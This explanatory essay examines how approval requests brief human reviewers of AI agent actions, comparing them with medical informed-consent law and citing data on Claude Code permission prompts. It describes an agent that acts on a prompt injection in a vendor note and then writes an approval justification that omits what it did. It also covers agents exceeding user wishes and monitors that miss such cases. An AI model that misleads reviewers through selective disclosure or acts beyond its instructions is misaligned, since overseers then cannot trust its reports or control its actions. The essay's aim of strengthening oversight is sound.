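# How much information to give a human before asking for approval of an AI action

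## What an approval request tells the reviewer, and how it can fail

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that acts in some environment instead of only answering questions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives the examples of fetching information from a website and clicking a button on a user's behalf. Given a task, an agent typically works out some steps, calls a tool (the software through which it acts), reads the result and picks the next step. Many steps, such as reading a file or adding up a column, have no effect outside the task. But others send an email, delete a record or spend money, and these may be impossible to undo.

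Developers often make an AI agent stop before a step with outside effects and send an approval request, which asks a person to allow or refuse the proposed action. That person, the reviewer, may be the user who set the task, an employee or a professional overseer. The briefing is everything the reviewer sees before deciding, including the action, its context, the reasons for it and any evidence. The reviewer may miss an important fact because the briefing is too short to include it or so long that it goes unread. The system asking for approval may also have chosen what went into the briefing.

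*Safety and approvals*, the French AI company Mistral's documentation for its agent Work, describes a typical approval process. Work stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected service, and the user picks one of three options. "Continue" approves that one action, "Always allow" lets the agent use the same function for the rest of the session without asking, and "Decline" cancels the action. Mistral tells users to verify the recipients, subject, content and destination before they click "Continue". Users can also open a record of each tool call and follow the agent's displayed reasoning.

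Other products differ in when the agent has to ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an approval policy that controls when its coding agent, Codex, must stop. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, Dots come with built-in rules for when to act alone and when to ask, and users can add their own. For the approval screen, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain-language summary of the action, a colour showing how easily the user could reverse it, buttons to approve, reject or modify, and a panel that opens to show the agent's reasons and earlier steps.

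### The supplier invoices

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with four approval screens, opens with a case that shows the difficulty. An agent has the job of reconciling a company's supplier invoices, and the user has told it to send "summary totals only" to an outside auditor. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note that contains instructions to the AI system, an attack called prompt injection. The agent follows the instructions and copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

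Nothing in the request looks wrong, since the user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The send breaks the user's instruction only because of what went into the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the proposed action to what came before. A transfer to a prohibited recipient would be a local violation, visible in the request itself.

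Suppose first that the reviewer sees only one line: "Send report.csv to the auditor?" Approving this seems sensible, but in this case it would be a mistake. More detail about the action does not help much. Under the Model Context Protocol (2024), a standard for connecting language models to tools, applications should show the user a tool's inputs before the call, to avoid malicious or accidental data leaks. This can help the reviewer catch a swapped attachment or a lookalike address. Here, though, the address is correct and the file name is the expected one, so the reviewer cannot find the problem without opening the file.

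A full trace, the complete record of the agent's steps, gives the reviewer all the evidence: the user's original restriction to "summary totals only", the step where the agent selected raw rows, the step where it wrote report.csv, and the pending send. But the reviewer has to find those entries among the file reads and searches, see that they are connected, and check them against the restriction. That might take a minute for a dozen steps, but most people would probably not do it for several hundred before approving a routine email.

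Finally, suppose the agent writes a paragraph to justify the request. It says that it has matched the invoices against the ledger, that the auditor is on the approved list, and that report.csv contains the figures the auditor needs to finish on time. All of this could be true, and the paragraph takes ten seconds to read and is far more pleasant than the log, but the agent has left out the raw rows. This can happen even if the agent isn't hostile. The injected text has in effect become part of its task, so it may describe copying the rows as ordinary preparation or not mention it at all.

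### An empty approval and a misled one

Approving the one-line prompt creates a record that a human agreed, but it gives almost no information about whether the action was acceptable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. In the invoice case, the user had permitted messages to the auditor and had asked for totals. The one-line prompt lets the reviewer check the message against that permission, but not against the request.

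The log and the justification fail differently, because both give the reviewer plenty to read. Information overload occurs when added material lowers the quality of a decision because the reader cannot process it. A long enough briefing can cause it on the first request. Habituation is the loss of attention to a prompt that appears often and is nearly always harmless. Even a ten-word prompt can cause it by the fiftieth appearance. The remedies can conflict. If a company cuts every briefing to one line to avoid overload but then sends more of them, it may replace overload with habituation. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) points out that people often grant more than they should when prompts overwhelm them, and that commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI tend to rely on frequent prompts.

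The agent wrote the paragraph, so it also chose which facts to include. Selective disclosure means telling only true things, but choosing which ones to tell in order to influence the decision. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the system did and what drove its choice. In the invoice case, a faithful account would mention the raw rows and say that text in a vendor's note had led the agent to copy them. An account can describe the events correctly but still give the wrong cause, and this can happen without any aim to influence anyone if the model produces a plausible reason that wasn't the real one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists both problems among the difficulties of overseeing agents. An agent's reasoning may not reflect what drove an action, and its reports may conceal failures.

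Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent's briefings can drift towards whatever gets approved, without bad intent from anyone. Developers train and evaluate systems partly on how users respond, and a tired reviewer approves quickly and accepts a rationale because it is fluent. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training favours similar briefings, and the system moves towards confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. This is an argument about incentives from a position paper, and its strength depends on how far developers treat approvals as evidence of good work. That premise seems plausible, since approvals are easier to collect than careful judgements of quality.

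Overreliance is accepting an AI proposal that is wrong. Whether reviewers do this depends a lot on how much time and effort they need to check a claim. If checking the contents of report.csv means finding the file in another application and working out how the agent made it, many people will trust the agent instead. If the briefing has a link that opens the file at its first rows, checking takes seconds. An addition to a briefing can therefore make the reviewer's job easier if it is a quick way to test a claim already there, but harder if it is one more claim to assess.

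### What informed consent requires

Medicine and research ethics have dealt for decades with a similar situation, in which an expert proposes something and a less informed person has to say yes or no. *The Belmont Report*, the US Department of Health and Human Services' statement of principles for research on human subjects, divides the consent process into information, comprehension and voluntariness. All three apply to approval requests, with some changes.

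Information, or disclosure, means that the briefing contains the facts relevant to the decision. For the invoices, these are the user's restriction, the recipient and the file's contents. The complete log contains all of them, but the one-line prompt and the agent's paragraph do not.

Comprehension means that the reviewer has taken those facts in. The Belmont Report treats the manner and context of disclosure as being as important as the content. It warns against presenting information in a disorganised and rapid way, allowing too little time, or limiting the opportunity for questions. Giving the reviewer a raw log comes close to the disorganised and rapid presentation it describes. The report also makes investigators responsible for finding out whether the subject has understood. Buttons marked Continue and Decline record the user's choice but don't show what the user understood when making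 it.

The Belmont Report defines voluntary consent as consent free of coercion (a threat of harm made to obtain compliance) and undue influence (an improper reward or other overture made for the same purpose). A reviewer is more likely to feel pressure from a task that can't continue until they answer, or from an employer who measures output, than from an agent's threats. The briefing can also put pressure on them. The Belmont Report says it is impossible to state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives an example close to that line, in which a doctor puts the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis. The prognosis is true and complete, but the order can still help persuade the patient. An agent's paragraph that opens and closes with the auditor's approved status would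 work in the same way.

The analogy with informed consent is limited because a patient consents to something that will happen to her own body, while a reviewer often decides about other people's interests, in this case those of the suppliers whose invoices are about to leave the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some bioethicists consider informed consent a patient's right and not her duty, so she may ask her doctor to spare her the details. A reviewer whose job is to protect other people's data can hardly claim the same freedom. A reviewer may also answer dozens of requests in a day, while few patients sign consent forms that often.

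### Four things that can vary

The amount of information is only one of the things a designer can change about an approval screen. Debates about these screens tend to focus on it, with one side asking for more transparency and the other for fewer interruptions.

The order and format of the information also matter. If the complete log is rearranged so that the words "summary totals only" appear just above the approval button, next to the entries that record where the contents of report.csv came from, the reviewer has the same facts but much less to reconstruct.

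A briefing can come from the agent seeking approval, a separate program that records tool calls as they happen, or a person. An institution can also standardize the briefing, fixing its contents and order in advance so that the system asking for approval doesn't choose them. Users can do a modest version of this themselves. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* suggests telling the agent to show the full cost of any purchase, including shipping, taxes and recurring charges, before asking for approval, and never to send a message until the user has approved its exact wording and recipients. An instruction to an agent is weaker than a form the agent cannot alter, but it also lets the person who has to decide set the list of facts.

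The last is whether anyone checks the briefing before the reviewer relies on it. A briefing is adversarially checked if a second party, rewarded for finding faults, has had a chance to challenge it before the reviewer decides. In the invoice case, a second AI system with access to the log could look for the most damaging true thing to say about the proposed send, which might well be the raw rows. This helps only if the second system can see the relevant steps and is not vulnerable to the same injected text.

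When judging a change to an approval request, it is important to separate the effect of how much information it gives from the effect of who wrote it. Suppose a company replaces its one-line prompt with three paragraphs written by the agent, and reviewers start to approve more bad requests. Critics of long briefings and critics of agent-written ones could both cite this result as evidence, because the length and the author changed at the same time.

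### Why one approval rate is not enough

Judging a briefing also requires some measure of how well reviewers decide with it. The unsafe approval rate is the share of requests that should be refused but are approved:

unsafe approval rate = bad requests approved ÷ all bad requests

Taken alone, this number is easy to improve. A reviewer who refuses everything has an unsafe approval rate of zero, and so does a screen so alarming that everyone clicks Decline. Neither is any use, because the agent can no longer do its work. Hossain and colleagues therefore pair it with the legitimate approval rate, the share of acceptable requests that are approved:

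legitimate approval rate = acceptable requests approved ÷ all acceptable requests

The gap between the approval rates for good and bad requests roughly indicates whether reviewers can tell the two apart. The gap is zero if a reviewer refuses everything or approves everything. It is also zero, on average, if a reviewer ignores the briefing and approves 70% of requests at random. If a new screen lowers both rates by the same number of points, it may have made reviewers more cautious without making them better at spotting problems.

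Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a reviewer works when bad requests are rare. If 10 requests in 1,000 deserve refusal, a reviewer who approves all of them without reading is right 99% of the time but lets every bad one through.

The two rates also help show whether a longer briefing is worthwhile. Suppose that, for the same 1,000 requests with 10 bad ones, a fuller briefing lowers the unsafe approval rate from 40% to 30% and the legitimate approval rate from 98% to 96%. Reviewers would stop one more bad action and refuse about 20 more acceptable ones. If each request also took 20 seconds longer to read, they would spend about five and a half more hours reading. That may be worthwhile if the bad action would send confidential supplier records to an outsider, but not if the worst outcome is a misplaced calendar invitation.

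Calculating either rate requires deciding which requests should have been refused. This is easy in the invoice case because the user wrote the restriction down. But if the user never stated a wish, or would have changed their mind on seeing the file, two careful people could classify the same requests differently and get different rates.

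## Medical consent: how law and research ethics settled how much to tell a patient

When patients have sued over a risk that nobody mentioned, courts have used different standards to decide whether the doctor should have mentioned it. The oldest, the reasonable-doctor standard, requires doctors to tell patients what responsible doctors normally tell them. The reasonable-patient standard requires doctors to tell patients whatever a sensible person in the patient's position would want to know. The particular-patient standard also covers what the individual patient would want to know, given her own worries and circumstances.

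A company designing an approval request faces the same choice. It could include what other developers include, what an ordinary user would want to know, or what matters to the particular user who wrote "summary totals only".

### Canterbury v. Spence

In December 1958, Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI, developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. William Spence, a neurosurgeon, suspected a ruptured disc and told him he would need a laminectomy, an operation that removes part of a vertebra. Canterbury didn't object or ask what the operation involved. When his mother asked whether it was serious, Spence told her it was no more so than any other operation. The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still walked on crutches at the trial nine years later.

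Spence testified that paralysis follows roughly 1% of laminectomies, even without a fall. He thought it bad practice to tell patients this, because it might deter them from surgery they needed or upset them enough to endanger its success. The trial judge ruled for Spence without sending the case to the jury. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that ruling in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) and ordered a new trial.

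Most American courts at the time asked whether doctors in the community customarily disclosed the risk. The D.C. Circuit doubted that such customs existed and suspected that doctors who testified to a custom of silence might only be giving their own opinions. More fundamentally, it objected that the patient has the right to decide, and a profession that sets its own disclosure rules can limit that right as much as it likes.

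The court then made materiality the test for what a doctor must disclose. A risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person deciding whether to go ahead, in what the doctor knew or should have known to be the patient's situation. The court rejected "full" disclosure as unrealistic for doctors and mostly useless to patients. It also rejected a rule that doctors must disclose whatever the patient turned out to care about, because a doctor can't read minds and a court should judge her on what she could foresee.

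Whether a risk is material depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm, so even a very small chance of death or serious disability can be material. The doctor should also explain the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment. She can leave out dangers that people generally know about, such as infection after surgery, and any that the patient already knows about.

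A patient who shows that an undisclosed risk was material must still show that the silence caused the harm. The D.C. Circuit asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided with adequate information, rather than relying on the patient's own word, because an injured patient will naturally say that he would have refused. According to *Inspiration of Informed Consent Dead at 78*, an article from AORN, the association of operating-room nurses, the second jury found against Canterbury, partly because he had agreed to another operation after the first left him partly paralysed. The D.C. Circuit affirmed the verdict in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1975).

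### Montgomery v. Lanarkshire

British courts kept a version of the reasonable-doctor standard for longer. Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what she had done. The House of Lords applied this test to disclosure in 1985, with some qualifications. The UK Supreme Court ended that approach in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

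Nadine Montgomery was a little over five feet tall, had diabetes and was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers tend to have larger babies, and in 9–10% of their vaginal deliveries the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis, an emergency called shoulder dystocia. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't tell her about this risk. Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but she had not asked about specific risks. During the delivery the baby's shoulder got stuck, and he was short of oxygen for 12 minutes. He was born with cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm.

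McLellan told the court that she had not warned Montgomery about shoulder dystocia because she considered the chance of grave harm to the baby very small. She also believed that most women would ask for a caesarean section if she mentioned the risk, which she thought was not in their interests. The Scottish courts accepted that responsible doctors might have said nothing, and Montgomery lost twice before the Supreme Court allowed her appeal.

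The Supreme Court adopted a two-part test. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second part comes from *Rogers v Whitaker*, an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye and whose operation carried a risk of blindness in the other, which mattered more to her than it would to most people. Doctors don't have to guess at concerns they have no reason to know about.

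McLellan's defence was some of the best evidence against her, because if she expected women to choose differently once they heard about a risk, the risk was material to their choice. The court also used her testimony to settle causation, since she had said that Montgomery would no doubt have requested a caesarean. The same reasoning applies to the supplier invoices. If an agent leaves out the raw rows because mentioning them would probably lead to a refusal, the omission is hard to defend as a way to keep the briefing short.

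The Scottish courts had also focused on the wrong risk, that of grave injury to the baby. In cases of shoulder dystocia involving diabetic mothers, the chance of nerve damage to the arm was about 1 in 500, and the chance of cerebral palsy or death from a trapped cord was below 1 in 1,000. The Supreme Court looked at the chance of shoulder dystocia itself, which was roughly 1 in 10. Shoulder dystocia could be frightening and dangerous for the mother even if the baby was unharmed. All these figures are accurate, but a doctor who quotes only the smallest makes the decision look easy. Likewise, an agent could truthfully report that an auditor is very unlikely to misuse a file, when the user's concern is whether the raw rows leave the company at all.

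The trial judge had held that Montgomery's worries didn't trigger a duty to explain, because she had not asked about specific risks. The Supreme Court considered her worries plainly relevant. This is a reason to be cautious about approval screens that put the important facts behind a "details" button, because a reviewer who doesn't know that the agent read a malicious vendor's note has no particular reason to press the button.

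### What a doctor may leave out

Both courts allowed doctors to stay silent in some situations. In an emergency, a doctor can treat an unconscious patient without a discussion, although the D.C. Circuit expected the doctor to try to reach a relative if there was time. Both courts also recognised a "therapeutic exception" when the information itself would seriously harm the patient, for instance by leaving her too distraught to decide rationally.

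The courts kept the therapeutic exception narrow. The D.C. Circuit warned that it could otherwise "devour the disclosure rule itself", and said a doctor can't use it just because the patient might refuse treatment the doctor thinks is necessary. The UK Supreme Court took the same view of McLellan's policy. Once Montgomery knew the considerations on both sides, McLellan could explain why she thought vaginal delivery was the better option, if she did.

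The Supreme Court also accepted a patient's choice not to hear about the risks. Under the Common Rule, the US government's policy on research with human subjects, an ethics committee called an institutional review board can similarly waive consent. The research must pose no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the study must be impracticable without it. A company that lets an agent read files without asking makes a similar judgement about low-risk actions, although usually without a committee's review.

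The Common Rule also has a counterpart to the "Always allow" button. Since the 2017 revision, researchers have been able to ask for "broad consent" to store a person's identifiable data or tissue and use it in later studies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the request must describe the types of research that might follow, the material involved, whether researchers might share it and what kinds of institution might use it. A review board then checks that the person's consent covers each later study. An "Always allow" button that names only a function gives the user much less information and doesn't protect them if the agent later uses that function for something they didn't have in mind.

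### Longer forms, and a short section at the front

Neither court thought more information was always better. The Supreme Court wanted doctors to have a conversation that leaves the patient understanding her condition and her options. It said a doctor doesn't fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that she can't be expected to grasp, or by routinely demanding a signature.

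Research consent, by contrast, moved towards long written documents. Regulators require a list of elements, including the study's purpose, procedures, risks and benefits, and have extended the list over time. The 2017 revision, for example, added statements about the future use of data and tissue and, where relevant, about commercial profit and whole genome sequencing. Each addition is easy to justify alone, and sponsors and universities risk more by leaving something out than by boring the reader. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products in the US, complained that too many forms are "lengthy and difficult for potential research participants to understand" (quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *FDA and OHRP Issue Joint Draft Guidance on Content, Organization, and Presentation*).

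Since January 2019, the revised Common Rule has required researchers to begin consent information with a concise presentation of the key information most likely to help a person understand "the reasons why one might or might not want to participate". The rest of the required material can follow.

This test covers reasons against taking part as well as reasons for it. A summary that describes a trial's possible benefits but leaves the side effects to page 14 would fail the test, even if every sentence in it were true. So would the agent's paragraph about the invoices, which contains only reasons to approve.

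In March 2024, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the US health department, and the FDA jointly issued a draft on how to write the opening section, *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent*. It recommends that the section generally be no more than a few pages, with the most important elements for that study at the start and the main risks on the first page if possible. The section doesn't have to include every required element, but researchers who list only some of the risks there should say so and give a page number or link for the others. OHRP and the FDA also suggest asking prospective subjects what information they would consider key.

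The link to the full list of risks matters most for an approval screen. A three-line summary that reads as complete gives the reviewer no reason to look further. If it includes the label "4 of 31 steps shown" and a link to the rest, the reviewer at least knows that steps are missing, though they may still not look.

The FDA still listed the guidance, *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent* (2024), as "Draft" and "Not for implementation" in 2026. The FDA proposed in 2022 to add the same key-information requirement to its own regulations, but it had not finalized that rule by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Common Rule may also change. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a plan to consider simplifying it. The examples given include clearer terminology and more exemptions for low-risk research,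 but not changes to the key-information section. Gill's *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026) reported in September that HHS was still working on its proposal.

### Do people understand short forms better?

It seems obvious that they should, but the trials give this only weak support.

Davis, Holcombe and colleagues (1998), in *Informed Consent for Clinical Trials*, gave 183 adults either a standard cancer-trial form or one written in much plainer language. People found the plainer form easier to read, but they scored about the same on the comprehension questions (58% with the plainer form and 56% with the standard one).

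A much larger comparison took place within START, an international trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment. Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A Randomized Trial Comparing Concise and Standard Consent Forms in the START Trial*, randomly assigned 154 clinical sites to use a standard or a concise consent form and surveyed 4,229 participants. The main measure was whether participants understood the purpose of randomization, the assignment of people to treatments by chance. About 80% of those with the concise form answered correctly, against 82% of those with the standard form. Total comprehension scores and satisfaction did not differ significantly either.

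The participants were deciding whether to join a real trial, and the sample was large enough to detect a modest effect. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that shortening a form does not improve understanding by itself, and equally good evidence that the extra pages were not helping. If understanding is the same either way, the shorter form is better because it takes less of everyone's time.

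Reviews of the wider literature are slightly more favourable to improved forms. Flory and Emanuel (2004), in *Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research*, found that improved forms raised understanding significantly in 6 of 15 trials, but they judged most of those six to be of limited quality. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Understanding in the Research Informed Consent Process*, reviewed 54 interventions and concluded that improved forms and longer discussions worked best. An "improved" form can be shorter, more plainly worded or better laid out, so these reviews can't show that length made the difference.

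The regulators also used evidence about layout to design their sample form. The original draft, FDA's *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent* (2024), based the form's format partly on a randomized experiment with leaflets for prescription drugs. People usually read such leaflets to learn how to take a medicine safely, which is a different task from deciding whether to join a study.

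Talking with participants has a better record. In Flory and Emanuel's review, three of five trials of extended discussion significantly improved understanding, and the other two showed trends toward improvement. Flory and Emanuel concluded that having a member of the study team or a neutral educator spend more time with each participant seemed to be the most effective method available. In conversation, a participant may say something that shows she has misunderstood, and the researcher can correct it immediately.

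Testing people and correcting their mistakes also raises scores. All five trials of this method in Flory and Emanuel's review found an improvement, although the reviewers cautioned that participants might have memorised answers without understanding them. *Improving Biobank Consent Comprehension* (Beskow, Lin and colleagues, 2017) tested both approaches in an online survey of 1,916 people, who read either a simplified or a traditional form for donating tissue to a research collection. The simplified form did no worse than the traditional one, but it didn't significantly help even the least educated group, which the researchers had expected to benefit. After the first quiz, participants reread the relevant passage for each question they had missed and answered another question on the same topic. Scores rose with both forms and at every level of education. Some of that rise would have come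 from people guessing correctly the second time, since they retried only the topics they had got wrong.

An approval screen could use this method by requiring an answer to a question such as "Does this file contain individual invoices?" before it enables the button. The reviewer would have to open the file to answer. That seems worth the trouble for an irreversible transfer of confidential records, but excessive for a calendar entry.

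All of these trials measured what people understood. They didn't measure how often people joined studies they should have refused, which would be the equivalent of the unsafe approval rate. A reviewer could pass a quiz on the agent's plan and still approve a bad request, because the quiz would cover only the facts in the briefing.

### How far the comparison with AI approval goes

Approving an AI action most resembles medical consent when the adviser has far more information than the person deciding. The D.C. Circuit based the doctor's duty to disclose partly on this gap, since the average patient understands little medicine and ordinarily has only the doctor to ask. Even an expert who lets an agent run for an hour is in a similar position, because only the agent has been through all the steps. Some agent actions are also as hard to undo as surgery, such as sending a confidential file that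 an outsider then opens.

Advisers in both settings may also have a stake in the answer. Spence and McLellan both appear to have wanted only a good outcome for the patient, yet each withheld a risk because disclosing it might have led to a decision they thought was wrong. An agent trained to complete tasks has a comparable bias towards "yes", whether or not it can be said to want anything. This is a good reason not to let the agent's developer define adequate disclosure by what other developers disclose. Materiality to the user is a better standard, and it is easy to apply in the invoice case because the user put the restriction in writing.

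In her concurring opinion in *Montgomery*, Lady Hale pointed out that most medical decisions are not simple yes/no answers, and that a patient can't judge a procedure without considering its alternatives. Approval screens tend to offer only a yes/no choice. A reviewer who instead sees "Send report.csv" next to "Send the totals only" may notice the difference without further explanation.

The comparison with medicine is much weaker on the volume of requests. The Supreme Court considered the objection that doctors don't have time to discuss every risk, and replied that the law should make even hurried doctors pause. A pause is reasonable before a birth or an operation, but someone supervising several agents who receives 200 requests in a day would need almost 17 hours to discuss each one for five minutes. Users of coding agents already approve nearly everything they are asked about. Critics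 of mandated disclosure argue that people mostly ignore required information even when they see it only occasionally, and repetition will hardly make them more attentive. Designers who want anything like medical consent would have to reserve it for a small number of important actions.

Doctors, like AI agents, often describe the procedure they are about to carry out, but their accounts can be checked in different ways. A patient can get a second opinion from a doctor with the same training. Courts can also question the first doctor under oath, and in both of these cases the doctor's own account of why they had kept quiet was central. An agent's answer to the same question may not reflect its actual reasons, so a separate record of its actions is more useful.

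AI agents also lack a doctor's professional duty to disclose. A doctor who hides a material risk can lose a lawsuit and perhaps her licence, which gives her a reason to disclose it even when she would prefer not to. A developer can train an agent to disclose, and a court might hold a company responsible for what the agent leaves out. But the agent has no licence to lose, and any liability for the briefing it writes would fall on someone else.

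Consent law offers the least guidance on third parties. Montgomery's decision affected her son as well as herself, and the Common Rule lets a legally authorized representative consent for someone who can't. In both cases, the person deciding has a recognised responsibility for the other. The user reconciling invoices has no such responsibility for the suppliers, who don't know about the request. The fact that a spreadsheet contains the suppliers' bank details, for example, could matter a great deal to them and very little to the user. A briefing could leave that fact out and still fully meet the particular-patient standard, with the user in the patient's place.

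## Permission prompts in coding agents: Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and changes software on the user's computer. It does this partly through the shell, a text interface for giving commands to the operating system, where a command can run a harmless test or wipe a disk.

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. Read-only commands, such as listing a folder, usually run without a prompt. Anthropic's example prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (npm test) and the line "This command requires approval". The user can approve the command, approve it and stop prompts for similar commands, approve it and switch to automatic checking, or refuse it. They can also attach a comment, which Claude receives as the reason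 if they refuse.

Claude Code's permission prompt is a very short briefing. The command it shows is the one that will run, but the agent writes the description, which may be inaccurate. The prompt leaves out the user's original instructions, the agent's earlier steps and the effects of the command.

### How often users say yes

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic estimates that the prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

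A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if only 3% deserved refusal. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow any code to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

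### The dangerous command

To measure the unsafe approval rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the unsafe command, and the other 86.4% approved it. Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and would have allowed 6 that testers blocked.

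The share of dangerous commands that the testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a mistake couldn't damage their own code. They also knew that the study was evaluating them, though not which behaviour it measured. That could have made them more careful or convinced them that nothing on the screen was real. A developer with a live database at risk might well do better. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of the dangerous commands.

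Anthropic does not report how often the testers approved harmless prompts, so it is unclear how many of the 143 recognised the danger and how many refused a prompt now and then. If they refused harmless prompts about as often as real users refuse prompts in general, their approval rates for harmless and dangerous prompts would differ by roughly 11 percentage points. The classifier also needs to be checked on harmless actions. In March, an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 taken from Anthropic employees' work.

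The decline over a session also has more than one possible explanation. Testers who had seen 50 prompts had usually been working longer, so tiredness could explain part of it. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

### Habituation in code review

Studies of code review have found a similar pattern over longer periods. Programmers propose changes to shared code in a "pull request", which a colleague reads and then approves or sends back. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The pull requests had not become smaller, and the approval rate for human-written ones in the same projects fell over the same period.

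Reviewers may have reasonably approved more of the agents' code because they had learned that it was usually good. The drop in comments fits this explanation as well as habituation. A study could only distinguish the two if the code contained known errors, like the dangerous command in Anthropic's study.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found signs of habituation in reviewers' behavior, with their approval rate rising steadily rather than jumping. The language of their reviews did not deteriorate in the way the researchers had expected, so a manager who only read the reviews might not notice a problem.

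A pull request contains the whole proposed change, far more than a Claude Code prompt does. If habituation explains these results, giving reviewers more information does not prevent it.

*Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of permission decisions, combined 18 interviews with a survey. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. These are self-reports, and people probably understate their own carelessness.

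About 77% of respondents checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to handle many prompts, as long as users can recognize the dangerous ones.

### Commands and their effects

Many dangerous commands look routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing the files on a user's computer. The reports covered 13 products, including Claude Code, and described 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

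Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects, so users lacked the information they needed to decide. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like an ordinary installation step but runs whatever code is in the file, which the prompt doesn't show.

These counts show that a careful reviewer can fail too, but they don't measure how often prompts fail, because people post about disasters more than about prompts that worked.

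Showing more, such as the code inside setup.py or the agent's reasons for running it, may not help, because many people already don't read everything they are shown. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that 42.1% of respondents sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Yet 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, which is useful after something goes wrong even if nobody reads it before each decision. The paper concluded that tools should make important information easier to find.

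Zhong and colleagues propose letting the command run before the user decides. Their system, YoloFS, holds the agent's changes in a separate layer and lists the files it has created, altered or deleted. The user then keeps or discards the changes. This doesn't work for secrets, since nobody can undo the leak of a password, so YoloFS can still stop and ask before an agent reads a sensitive file. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without it and needed fewer responses from the user. (Hossain and colleagues tested approval screens that show consequences before the action.)

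### Asking less often

Anthropic tries to reduce habituation by sending users fewer approval requests. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a second model checks actions that could do real harm. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous.

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

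In March the classifier missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Usually it identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as permission. Anthropic described the switch to auto mode as "arguably a regression" for anyone who already checks every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

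There is still a good argument for asking less often. Someone who sees three requests a day has time to read them, and each is more likely to deserve attention if the software has already allowed the routine ones. Testing this argument would require data on how well users judge the requests that reach them, which Anthropic's figures don't include.

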